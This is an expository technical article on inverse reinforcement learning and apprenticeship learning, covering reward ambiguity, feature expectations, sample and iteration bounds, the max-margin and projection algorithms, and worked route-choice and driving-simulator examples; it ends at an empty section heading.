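# Inferring Rewards from Demonstrations: Maximum Entropy, Maximum Margin and Gaussian Process Methods

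## What do these methods infer, and from what?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward an agent seems to be pursuing from a record of what it does. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an engineer writes a reward function that scores each situation or action with a number, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), a study of route finding on a road network of 200 million states, traces the problem to Rudolf Kálmán's 1964 work on what was then called "inverse optimal control". Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) gave three algorithms for it in terms that machine learning researchers still use.

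People often find it easier to do a task than to write down what doing it well means, which is the practical motive for inferring rewards from demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. A driver balances following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane and a dislike of changing lanes too often. A reward function for driving would need a number for each. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could supply those numbers. They report that, in practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Demonstrations, by contrast, can be easy to collect. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that car manufacturers can learn from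 their customers' driving.

A learned reward can be useful in situations where copying the driver's actions would fail. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing some example routes. A robot that has learned to prefer high speed limits and few stop signs can plan a route through streets that weren't in the examples, while one that has learned "turn right at this intersection" has no guidance at intersections the expert never visited. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that even a small change in the environment, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions, can make a copied policy useless without changing the reward.

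### The task with its reward removed

All the methods discussed here model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has six parts:

- a set S of states;
- a set A of actions;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a start distribution, from which the first state comes;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1;
- a reward r(s, a).

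"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In a model of driving, the states can be road segments and the actions the turns available at the end of each. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models the roads around Pittsburgh this way, with over 300,000 segments and 900,000 transitions between them. The destination of a trip is a state that the driver never leaves and that adds no further cost.

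A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a path, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …): the start distribution supplies s₀, the policy supplies a₀, the transition probabilities supply s₁, and so on. The discounted return of a path is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about a third. Models of routes usually set γ to 1, since every trip ends. The value of a policy, V(π), is the discounted return of the paths it produces, averaged over the randomness in both the policy and the transitions. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

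The forward problem is to find an optimal policy when all six parts are known. In the inverse problem, r is unknown, and the task is to find the reward function that best explains a set of demonstrations, which are paths τ₁, …, τ_m produced by an "expert". This is close to Arora and Doshi's formal definition. It makes strong assumptions, namely that the map and the transition probabilities are known and that every demonstrated state and action is observed without error. "Expert" means whoever gave the demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximise some reward, "without necessarily succeeding".

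### Why demonstrations do not settle the reward

If "best explains" means "makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal", then a reward r that is zero everywhere is always an answer, but a useless one. Every policy then has value zero, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with first noticing that such degenerate rewards fit the observations. Ng and Russell called degeneracy, meaning that the observed policy is optimal under a large set of rewards, a key issue in all the cases they treated.

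They also worked out exactly what that set looks like when the states are finite in number and the reward depends on the state alone. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* restates the result. Relabel the actions so that the expert takes action a₁ in every state, write the rewards of all the states as a vector r, and let P₁ and P_a be the matrices of transition probabilities under a₁ and under some other action a. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

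(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

in every component. The part (I − γP₁)⁻¹ r is the list of values, one for each state, of starting there and following the expert from then on. Multiplying it by P₁ − P_a gives, for each state, the advantage of the expert's action over action a in the value of the state that comes next. The condition is that this advantage is never negative.

The zero reward satisfies the condition, as 0 ≥ 0. If r satisfies it, so do 10r and r/1000, so the behaviour does not determine the reward's scale. Adding the same constant to the reward of every state changes nothing, because it raises all the values equally and the difference P₁ − P_a cancels it. The sum of any two rewards that satisfy the condition also satisfies it. The solutions therefore form a cone, with the useless zero reward at its tip.

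Gleave and Toyer separate the ambiguity that can change the optimal policy from the ambiguity that never does. Changing the reward's scale leaves the optimal policy the same, and so does potential shaping, which adds to the reward the discounted change in some function of state. A reward that differs from the expert's only in these ways is just as good for planning. The troublesome differences change the optimal policy only in states that no demonstration reaches. For example, if a driver lives nowhere near a ferry, a hundred of their trips give no evidence about how they would weigh a ferry crossing, and two rewards that match on every trip can differ completely on the crossing.

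More data would help with the ferry, but it cannot remove the ambiguity altogether. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, an observation they trace to a 1998 paper by Russell. Recovering the reward requires further assumptions about the expert or the form of the reward.

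### Features and the linear reward

The commonest assumption about form is that the reward depends on a state or action only through a short list of measurable properties. These are the features, φ(s, a), a vector with one entry per property: whether the segment has a toll, how many miles of interstate it contains, whether the turn is a hard left. A linear reward is a weighted sum of them,

r(s, a) = w·φ(s, a),

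and the unknown is now the weight vector w. When γ is 1, the return of a path depends only on its feature counts f(τ), the sum of the feature vectors along the path, since adding up w·φ step by step gives w·f(τ). For a policy, the corresponding quantity is its feature expectations, the expected discounted sum of feature vectors.

The first reason designers accept this restriction is that it leaves few numbers to learn. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 features to describe each Pittsburgh road segment's type, speed, number of lanes and the turns at its end. Their data came from 25 taxi drivers over twelve weeks. After discarding poor traces and setting aside 80 percent of the rest for testing, they had roughly 1,850 trips for training. Those trips are a reasonable basis for learning 22 weights, but they provide little data for learning a separate reward for each of 300,000 segments.

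We can also interpret the weights. Ziebart and colleagues converted theirs into seconds of driving time for each type of turn and each mile of a given road type. Each road segment added a further 1.4 seconds, which penalizes routes made up of many short roads. Abbeel and Ng recorded several driving styles in a simulator and reported the weights used for each learned policy. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for a "nice" driver and +0.234 for a "nasty" one who tried to hit other cars. Abbeel and Ng cautioned that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights themselves, however sensible they look, and the ambiguity described above justifies this caution.

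The learned weights also apply to new roads and destinations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper on the same taxi data, stress that their model learns a driver's preferences for combinations of road features rather than for particular roads, so it can predict choices on roads the driver has never used. Changing the destination changes only which state ends the trip, so trips to a thousand destinations can all be used to learn a single w. Part of this advantage comes from using rewards at all. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* notes that a table of rewards needs on the order of |S||A| numbers whatever the destination, while a table of policies needs |S|²|A|, because the correct turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going.

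The linear assumption restricts the reward only through the choice of features. Abbeel and Ng remark that with a separate feature for each state-action pair, a linear reward can be any reward function, because each weight is the reward of its own pair. But the assumption then loses its benefits, since a trip along one road no longer provides information about any other. In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, the states were the cells of a 128 by 128 grid, and the features recorded only which of 64 square blocks a cell belonged to. The assumption there was that all 256 cells of a block carry the same reward, which was true because they had built the grid that way. On a real road network, nobody can be sure that roads with the same features carry the same reward.

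### Four routes and eight trips

A small example lets us compare the methods on the same numbers. Each day, a driver chooses one of four routes to work, which differ in two features: whether the route has a toll and whether it goes over a hill. Each trip is an MDP that ends after a single decision with four actions, so discounting has no effect and a path's feature counts are the features of the route. The driver makes the following trips over eight days.

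| Route | Features (toll, hill) | Reward under w | Trips observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain | (0, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| toll | (1, 0) | w_toll | 3 |
| hill | (0, 1) | w_hill | 1 |
| both | (1, 1) | w_toll + w_hill | 1 |

Four of the eight trips had a toll and two had a hill, so the average feature counts are (0.5, 0.25). Because the reward is linear in these two features, the reward of the fourth route in the table must be the sum of the rewards of the second and third. The model therefore cannot represent the preferences of a driver who minds a hill only on toll roads, unless the designer adds a third feature for the combination.

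We can now look for weights that make the driver's behaviour optimal. If we use only the six trips that avoid the hill, the plain and toll routes must tie for best, which requires w_toll = 0 and w_hill ≤ 0. Any such w_hill works, including −1, −1000 and 0, so far too many answers fit the data. If we add the other two trips, the hill route must be as good as the plain one, so w_hill must also be 0, and the only linear reward under which all eight trips are optimal is the zero reward. A single trip over the hill is enough to rule out every informative answer, even though six of the eight trips clearly suggest that this driver would rather avoid the hill.

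Mixed records like this one are normal. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* cites earlier research on 102 drivers, in which only 35 percent of 2,517 routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. In its own survey, 21 students chose which of several routes they would take between familiar places under six conditions, such as rush hour or fresh snow. For one pair of endpoints with seven possible routes, no more than eight students chose the same route under any condition, and 15 of the 21 changed their choice as the conditions changed. If the features don't include snow, a driver who responds sensibly to it looks inconsistent.

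A usable method has to tolerate demonstrated paths that are not optimal and choose among the many rewards that fit them about equally well. Maximum margin methods look for reward weights that make the demonstrated paths score higher than the alternatives by a margin. Maximum entropy methods choose the most spread-out distribution over paths that still matches the demonstrated feature counts. Gaussian process methods start with a prior over whole reward functions and update it using the demonstrated paths.

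## Why do feature expectations determine how well a policy does?

The feature counts of the driver's eight trips average to (0.5, 0.25). If the reward is linear, that vector is enough to work out how much reward the driver collects per trip under any weights. The same is true of every policy in every MDP, and the proof takes three lines:

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

= E[ Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

= w · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = w·μ(π)

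The first line defines value, where E averages over the paths that π produces. The second substitutes the linear reward. The third moves w outside the average, which is valid because w is the same at every step of every path, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. The remaining average is μ(π), the policy's feature expectations.

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire call the name *feature expectations* "somewhat misleading", since the entries of μ are expected discounted totals. With γ = 0.99, a feature that always equals 1 has an entry of 1/(1−γ) = 100.

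In this identity, the policy, the map and the discount factor affect only μ, and the driver's preferences affect only w. In the four-route example the driver's value is 0.5 w_toll + 0.25 w_hill, so if w_toll = −2 and w_hill = −4, the average trip is worth −2. Any other policy with the same μ has the same value, whatever the weights are.

### Matching the vector without knowing the weights

A learner will rarely match the expert's vector μ_E exactly, so Abbeel and Ng extended the identity to near misses. They assume that every feature lies between 0 and 1 and that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. Suppose the learner finds a policy π whose vector lies within ε of μ_E in ordinary straight-line distance. Then

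|V(π) − V(π_E)| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε.

The first inequality holds because a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The second holds because the length of w, ‖w‖₂, is never more than the sum of the absolute values of its entries, ‖w‖₁, which is at most 1.

The argument uses only one fact about the true weights w, that their length is at most 1. The inequality holds for every such w, so the learner doesn't need to know which one is the expert's. The limit on length is a mild restriction, since behaviour doesn't determine the scale of the reward anyway. The argument also doesn't depend on how the learner found π, and Ambainis and Lim (2025), in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, reuse it for an algorithm designed to run on a quantum computer.

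Imitating the expert is therefore easier than recovering the reward. As Gleave and Toyer point out, many different weight vectors can produce policies with the expert's feature expectations, and all of those policies have the same expected return as the expert under the true reward.

The guarantee bounds the difference in performance in both directions, so, as Syed and Schapire observe, the learner can't do much better than the expert either. If the expert takes the toll road half the time out of habit, a learner that matches μ_E pays just as many tolls. The guarantee also applies only to the MDP in which the feature expectations were matched. If a road closes, the feature expectations of both policies change and may no longer match.

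Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tighten the inequality for weights whose absolute values sum to 1. The worst possible w then puts all its weight on the feature where the two policies differ most. The loss is therefore at most the gap in that feature, which is never larger than the straight-line distance. A policy with μ = (0.6, 0.35) is about 0.14 from our driver in straight-line distance, but its value can differ from the driver's by at most 0.1.

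Even the tighter bound can be a poor guide to which policy is better. Brown and Niekum recorded 100 steps of safe simulated driving, in which the car changed lanes at random, and compared three policies with it. The largest gap was 5.51 for a policy that drove safely but preferred the right lane, 4.11 for one that tried to hit other cars, and 1.93 for one that ignored other cars. By this measure, the only safe policy was the worst of the three. A car is always in some lane, so differences in lane choice add up at every step, while collisions are rarer. Although a small gap guarantees a small loss, a large gap shows only that the loss would be large under some reward, which may not match any driver's preferences.

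### Which vectors can a policy reach?

The occupancy measure makes the set of possible μ easier to picture. Write ρ(s, a) for the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. Each visit contributes φ(s, a), so

μ(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) φ(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. This is a linear function of ρ, and it usually compresses a great deal: ρ has one entry for every state-action pair and μ has one for every feature.

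Occupancy measures obey a conservation law. The discounted visits to a state s′ must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = P(s₀ = s′) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a),

where the last sum runs over all s and a. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, restate the classical result that nothing else is required. Any non-negative ρ that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy, meaning one that looks only at the current state. Dividing recovers the policy: π(a | s) is ρ(s, a) divided by the total for state s.

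*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that linear equations and inequalities like these describe a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. A linear map turns a polytope into another polytope, so the attainable vectors μ also form one. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the convex hull of the feature expectations of all deterministic policies, the smallest convex set that contains them. With |A| actions in each of |S| states, there are |A| to the power |S| such policies, so the whole polytope is impractical to compute for a task of realistic size.

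"Convex" means that any point on the line segment between two attainable vectors is also attainable. Abbeel and Ng reach such a point by mixing two policies. Before starting, the agent flips a coin that lands heads with probability λ, then follows π₁ for the whole path on heads and π₂ on tails. The mixture's vector is λμ(π₁) + (1−λ)μ(π₂).

The coin must be flipped only once, at the start. Suppose drivers can reach a bridge only by turning left at two junctions in a row. A driver who always turns left crosses it on every trip, and one who always turns right never does. Choosing between these two policies with one fair coin flip per trip gives a crossing on half the trips, the average of the two policies' rates. Flipping a coin at each junction instead gives a crossing on only a quarter of them.

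A single stationary policy can still do what the mixture does. Zahavy and colleagues cite a theorem showing that we can find this policy by averaging the two policies' occupancy measures and then dividing as before. In the bridge example, the mixture turns left at the first junction half the time, and after a left turn it always goes left again at the second. The stationary policy therefore flips a coin at the first junction and, after a left, always turns left. Like the mixture, it crosses on half the trips. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* uses the linear description of occupancy measures to produce a stationary policy instead of a mixture.

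In the four-route example the deterministic policies are the four routes themselves, with vectors (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The attainable set is the unit square with these corners. The driver's vector (0.5, 0.25) lies inside it, and many mixtures of routes reach the same point:

| | plain | toll | hill | both | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed trips | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | (0.5, 0.25) |
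| First mixture | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | (0.5, 0.25) |
| Second mixture | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | (0.5, 0.25) |

A driver who follows the first mixture pays a toll on every trip that crosses the hill, while a driver who follows the second never does both on the same trip. Their habits differ, but any reward that is linear in these two features gives both mixtures the same expected reward.

The picture also shows why only the zero reward made all eight trips optimal. For any other w, a small step from (0.5, 0.25) in the direction of w stays inside the square and raises w·μ, so another policy does better. Under a non-zero w, the feature expectations of an optimal policy must lie on the edge of the square.

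### Estimating the expert's vector

The learner doesn't see μ_E itself, only m demonstrated paths. The natural estimate is the average of their discounted feature sums:

μ̂_E = (1/m) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ), with the inner sum taken along path i.

A trip to work ends by itself, but in many MDPs the behaviour could go on for ever and the recording has to stop after some number of steps H. The missing part of each entry is at most γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + … = γᴴ/(1−γ). To keep it below a chosen error ε_H, the recording must last at least

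H = log(1/(ε_H(1−γ))) / log(1/γ)

steps. With γ = 0.99 the largest possible return is 100, and holding the truncation error to 1 takes 459 steps.

Chance causes a second error, because a few lucky or unlucky paths can shift the average, even to a point outside the polytope. For example, if a driver's only recorded trip happened to have only green lights, no policy can match that trip's feature vector on average.

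Abbeel and Ng worked out how many paths are enough to make this error small, treating the paths as independent. Take one feature first. Its discounted sum along a path, multiplied by (1−γ), lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of m independent numbers in that range can stray from its true mean:

P(error > τ) ≤ 2 exp(−2τ²m).

The learner needs its estimates of all k feature expectations to be accurate at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one estimate is inaccurate is at most the sum of the individual bounds, 2k exp(−2τ²m).

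The final step is to choose τ. Abbeel and Ng allow half of ε for the estimate and leave the other half for the learner's failure to match the estimate exactly. If each of the k entries is within ε/(2√k) of the truth, the whole vector is within ε/2 in straight-line distance. After rescaling by (1−γ), this means τ = (1−γ)ε/(2√k). Substituting it and requiring the failure probability to be at most δ gives

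m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ).

If a task has 64 features and γ = 0.99, and the learner should come within 10 of the expert's value (a tenth of the largest return) with 95 percent confidence, then ε(1−γ) = 0.1 and the bound is (128/0.01) · log(2560), or about 100,000 trajectories. For the learner to come within 1, the bound rises to about ten million.

### Why is the bound so loose?

Those values of k and γ come from Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment, in which the learner needed only a few demonstrated paths to approach the expert's performance. In their driving simulator, they estimated μ_E for each driving style from one two-minute recording of 1,200 steps. The bound is correct, but it is based on worst cases at several steps, and those cases are rare.

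The 100,000 is roughly the product of 100 from 1/(ε(1−γ))², 128 from 2k, and 7.8 from the logarithm. The factor k comes from the √k in the choice of τ, which converts errors in single features into straight-line distance. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, this conversion is unnecessary because the largest error in a single feature bounds the error in value. Repeating the derivation with τ = (1−γ)ε/2 then removes the factor k and leaves about 1,600 trajectories.

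Syed and Schapire proved a bound of this form for their own algorithm and believe that the analysis also covers Abbeel and Ng's. Their version replaces ε with ε′, which is at most a third as large, and this brings the requirement in this example to about 14,000 demonstrations. The union bound inflates the requirement much less, because the number of features now appears only inside the logarithm, so going from one feature to 64 roughly doubles the number of demonstrations.

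Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of each discounted sum, so its bound must cover the case where a feature totals 0 on half of the expert's paths and 100 on the other half. Most experts are far more consistent. In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), which studies learners that can also practise in the environment, the number of demonstrations scales with σ²/ε², where σ² is the variance of the expert's return. An expert whose returns have a standard deviation of 5 instead of 50 therefore needs to give only a hundredth as many demonstrations.

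Brown and Niekum measured how much the looseness matters in practice. They used small grid worlds with eight features and γ = 0.9, where no two policies can differ in value by more than 20. Syed and Schapire's Hoeffding-style bound limited the loss to about 143 after one demonstration and about 48 after nine. Both limits exceed 20, so they ruled out nothing. Brown and Niekum's alternative samples rewards that make the demonstrated actions likely and takes a high percentile of the resulting losses. It gave a limit of 0.94 after one demonstration, which the Hoeffding-style bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to match. The new guarantee is weaker, since it relies on a model of how the expert chooses actions and held in 98 percent of trials instead of all of them.

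The remaining factor, 1/(ε(1−γ))², is harder to remove. In *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) studied learners that see the expert's feature vectors but not the actions. They count single feature vectors, whereas Abbeel and Ng count whole paths, so only the dependence on ε is comparable. Their algorithm needs a number of expert samples proportional to 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, and they proved that no algorithm of this kind can do better in the worst case.

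The hard case has a good state and a bad state, and an expert who spends only slightly more than half the time in the good one. Working out which state is good is like detecting a slight bias in a coin, which takes a number of flips that grows with the inverse square of the bias. A learner that also sees the actions of a deterministic expert can avoid this by copying them, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows only as 1/ε. Reducing the demonstrations to features can therefore greatly increase the number needed for high accuracy, even when the reward is linear.

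## How can a learner match an expert without finding the expert's reward?

A policy whose feature expectations are close to μ_E gets nearly as much reward as the expert, whatever the true weights are. There are too many policies to try them all, so the apprenticeship learning algorithm of Abbeel and Ng finds such a policy by solving a series of ordinary MDPs with invented rewards. It chooses each reward so that the expert outperforms the policies found so far by as much as possible.

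### Guess a reward, solve the MDP, repeat

The algorithm keeps a list of policies, which starts with a single arbitrary one. It then repeats four steps:

1. Find the weights w under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest possible margin t.
2. Stop if t is at most ε.
3. Otherwise, find an optimal policy for the reward w·φ.
4. Compute that policy's feature expectations and add it to the list.

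The first step is the inverse reinforcement learning step, and its weights w are a guess at what the expert might want. The third step adds a policy that is optimal for w to the list. Since this policy does at least as well as the expert under w, the expert can no longer score higher than every policy on the list under those weights.

Finding the weights is a small optimisation problem:

maximise t over w and t, subject to

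w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π_j) + t for every policy π_j on the list, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1.

Without the limit on the length of w, doubling the weights would double the margin. The limit involves squares of the weights, so this is a quadratic program rather than a linear one, but standard software can solve it.

A support vector machine solves the same problem. It is a classifier that separates two groups of points with the flat boundary farthest from the nearest points on either side. If we label μ_E as +1 and the vectors of the listed policies as −1, w is the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary.

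Mixing the listed policies can produce any vector in the convex hull of their vectors. The margin t is the distance from μ_E to the nearest point of this hull, and w points from that point towards μ_E. Each guess w is therefore a direction in which the available mixtures still fall short of the expert.

Once t is small enough, there are two ways to finish. A second quadratic program can find the nearest point of the hull and the mixture that produces it. By Carathéodory's theorem, this mixture needs at most k + 1 policies for k features, however long the list is. Alternatively, a person can choose a policy from the list. For any weights of length at most 1, at least one listed policy comes within ε of the expert, but which one depends on the weights. This option only makes sense if the person can recognise good behaviour on sight.

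### Running it on the four routes

Suppose the list starts with the plain route, whose vector is (0, 0). The driver's vector is (0.5, 0.25).

| Round | Policies on the list | w (toll, hill) | Margin t | Policy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plain | (0.894, 0.447) | 0.559 | both |
| 2 | plain, both | (0.707, −0.707) | 0.177 | toll |
| 3 | plain, both, toll | (0, 0) | 0 | – |

In the first round, the driver has more tolls and more hills than the list, so w points along (0.5, 0.25) and the best route is the one with both. Mixtures of plain and both lie on the diagonal of the unit square, where the nearest point to the driver is (0.375, 0.375). That point has too few tolls and too many hills, so the second w points along (1, −1) and the best route is toll. The three vectors now form a triangle around the driver's vector, so the margin is zero. The output mixture takes plain with probability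 0.5, toll with 0.25 and both with 0.25.

The weight on hills was 0.447 in the first round and −0.707 in the second. No round's w can be taken as the driver's reward. The first is a poor guess because it gives hills a positive weight, although the driver avoided the hill on six days out of eight. The last round leaves only the zero reward.

The result also depends on the arbitrary first policy. If the list starts with toll, the first weights are (−0.894, 0.447) and the algorithm adds the hill route. The second weights are (−0.707, −0.707) and it adds plain. It then stops with toll at 0.5, hill at 0.25 and plain at 0.25. Both outputs appeared earlier as mixtures with the driver's feature expectations but different habits.

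Keeping the whole list of policies is essential. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an article on AI alignment, treats the procedure as a game between two learners and points out that they can cycle if each responds only to the other's last move. Suppose, in the four-route example, that the weights only had to separate the driver from the newest policy. The driver has more tolls and hills than the plain route, so after the plain route the algorithm would choose the route with both. The driver has fewer of each than that route, so the algorithm would then return to the plain route. It would alternate between these two routes forever and never find the toll route.

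### A version without the quadratic program

Abbeel and Ng's projection method replaces the list with a single point μ̄, the vector of the current mixture. The weights are simply w = μ_E − μ̄. After solving the MDP for these weights, the algorithm moves μ̄ along the line towards the new policy's vector μ_new and stops at the point closest to μ_E:

μ̄ ← μ̄ + α(μ_new − μ̄), where α = (μ_new − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ_new − μ̄‖².

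α is the new policy's share in the mixture, and the shares of all earlier policies are multiplied by 1 − α. If an estimate of μ_E from a few demonstrations falls outside the attainable set, α can be above 1 or below 0. Zahavy and colleagues clip α to between 0 and 1 so that the result is still a mixture.

On the four routes, the first two rounds are the same as before. After adding toll, the projection method is still 0.043 away from the driver, whereas the max-margin version has reached zero. The projection method can only move towards the newest policy, so it can't rebalance the shares of plain and both against each other. It has to add plain again, which reduces the distance to 0.022, and then toll again, which reduces it to 0.012. Each round requires solving an MDP, which is usually the slowest part, so a faster way of choosing weights saves little time if it needs many more rounds.

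### How many rounds does it need?

Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions stop after a number of rounds of order

k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)).

The proof shows that every round shrinks the distance to the expert by at least a fixed factor. Suppose the current mixture is at distance d from μ_E. The new policy is optimal for the reward that points from μ̄ towards μ_E. The expert's own policy was one of the candidates, so the new vector must lie at least as far in that direction as μ_E does. It may also lie off to one side, by some distance p. The line from μ̄ to the new vector then passes within

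d · p/√(p² + d²)

of μ_E. The closest point lies between μ̄ and the new vector, so a mixture can reach it.

With features between 0 and 1, any two feature vectors are at most √k/(1−γ) apart, so p is at most √k/(1−γ). While d is larger than ε, each round therefore multiplies the distance by at most √k/√(k + (1−γ)²ε²). This factor is below 1, and the bound is the number of rounds needed to bring the distance from √k/(1−γ) down to ε at this rate. The argument also covers the max-margin version, because the nearest point of the whole hull is never further away than the nearest point on one line inside it.

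The bound is very pessimistic. With 64 features, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, it is about 56,000 rounds, while Abbeel and Ng ran their driving experiments for 30. The proof covers the worst case, in which each new policy lands as far off to the side as possible. In the first round on the four routes, it guarantees only that the distance falls to 93 percent of its previous value, but the distance actually falls to 32 percent.

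Zahavy and colleagues showed that the projection method is a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a general optimisation method from 1956. Frank–Wolfe minimises a convex function over a convex set by repeatedly finding the point in the set furthest downhill and moving part of the way there. Here the function is half the squared distance to μ_E, the set is the polytope of attainable vectors, and finding the furthest point downhill means solving an MDP. They note that the name "projection method" is ironic, because the appeal of Frank–Wolfe is that it never has to project onto the polytope.

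The connection brought two improvements. The standard analysis of Frank–Wolfe removes the logarithm from Abbeel and Ng's bound. A known variant with "away steps" can also take weight off unhelpful earlier policies, and its error falls by a constant factor per round, so the number of rounds grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². That factor depends on the shape of the polytope, and Zahavy and colleagues left open how to bound it from the properties of the MDP. The result therefore doesn't predict the number of rounds for a given task. In their experiments on a 5 by 5 grid and a driving simulator, away steps sped up convergence.

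Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, identified the max-margin version as "fully corrective" Frank–Wolfe, which rebalances all the earlier policies in every round and has a faster theoretical convergence rate. They say Abbeel and Ng's experiments had already shown this advantage, but Abbeel and Ng reported similar speeds for the two versions over 40 gridworld runs, with the projection method slightly faster.

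### The gridworld and the driving styles

In Abbeel and Ng's 128 by 128 gridworld, the agent can move in four directions, but 30 percent of its moves fail and send it in a random direction. The features are 64 blocks of cells, which they call "macrocells". Each macrocell has a 10 percent chance of carrying a positive reward, and the expert follows the optimal policy for the resulting reward.

Abbeel and Ng compared apprenticeship learning with three ways of copying the expert. The first repeated the expert's action in any cell the expert had visited in the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere. The other two used a single rule for each macrocell: one always took the expert's most frequent action there, and the other chose actions at random with the expert's frequencies. Apprenticeship learning came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than any of them. The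 two methods with one rule per macrocell never reached the expert's level, because the best direction can differ between cells of the same macrocell. Specifying in advance which macrocells had rewards, but not the size of those rewards, further reduced the number of demonstrations apprenticeship learning needed.

The comparison favoured apprenticeship learning in two ways. The algorithm could plan with the exact transition probabilities, while the copying methods used only the demonstrations. It was also scored on the best policy on its list, as judged by the true reward, which nobody would know in a real application.

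The driving experiment had no true reward. The simulated car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could choose one of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Because it couldn't brake, it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a collision. Five of the 15 features recorded the car's lateral position and ten the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the authors demonstrated each of five styles for two minutes. The styles were:

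- nice: avoid collisions, and prefer lanes further to the right;
- nasty: hit as many cars as possible;
- right lane nice: stay in the right lane, but leave the road to avoid hitting cars;
- right lane nasty: drive off the road on the right, but return to hit cars in the right lane;
- middle lane: stay in the middle and ignore other cars.

The table compares the feature expectations, as discounted shares of driving time, of each demonstration and the learned policy. The last column gives the largest, in absolute value, of the six weights that Abbeel and Ng published for each style.

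| Style | Collision: expert / learned | Right lane: expert / learned | Largest published weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.598 / 0.604 | collision, −0.077 |
| nasty | 0.117 / 0.133 | 0.470 / 0.576 | collision, +0.234 |
| right lane nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.706 / 0.745 | collision, −0.106 |
| right lane nasty | 0.060 / 0.057 | 0.291 / 0.267 | collision, +0.108 |
| middle lane | 0.060 / 0.054 | 0.000 / 0.000 | middle lane, +0.813 |

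The learned policies match the demonstrated collision rates quite closely, but they match the time spent in each lane less well. The nasty demonstrator spent 47 percent of the time in the middle lane, while the learned policy spent only 32 percent there. This makes little difference to the nasty style, which is to hit cars in whatever lane they are in.

The last two styles had the same collision rate in the demonstrations, 0.060, for different reasons. The right lane nasty driver tried to hit cars, and the largest published weight for that style is on collisions. The middle lane driver hit whatever was in the way, and the weight on collisions is 0.009, about a ninetieth of the weight on the middle lane. In these two cases, the weights plausibly explain why the collisions happened.

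A person chose each of these policies by inspection from those the algorithm produced in 30 rounds. Abbeel and Ng's conclusion that the algorithm could "qualitatively" mimic every style therefore rests partly on human judgement about which policy looked right. Using the mixture would have avoided this choice, but a mixture can match the expert's average behaviour without resembling the expert on any single drive. For example, a mixture of a reckless driver and a very careful one can have the same collision rate as a driver who has a few collisions on every trip.

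### How can a learner beat the expert?

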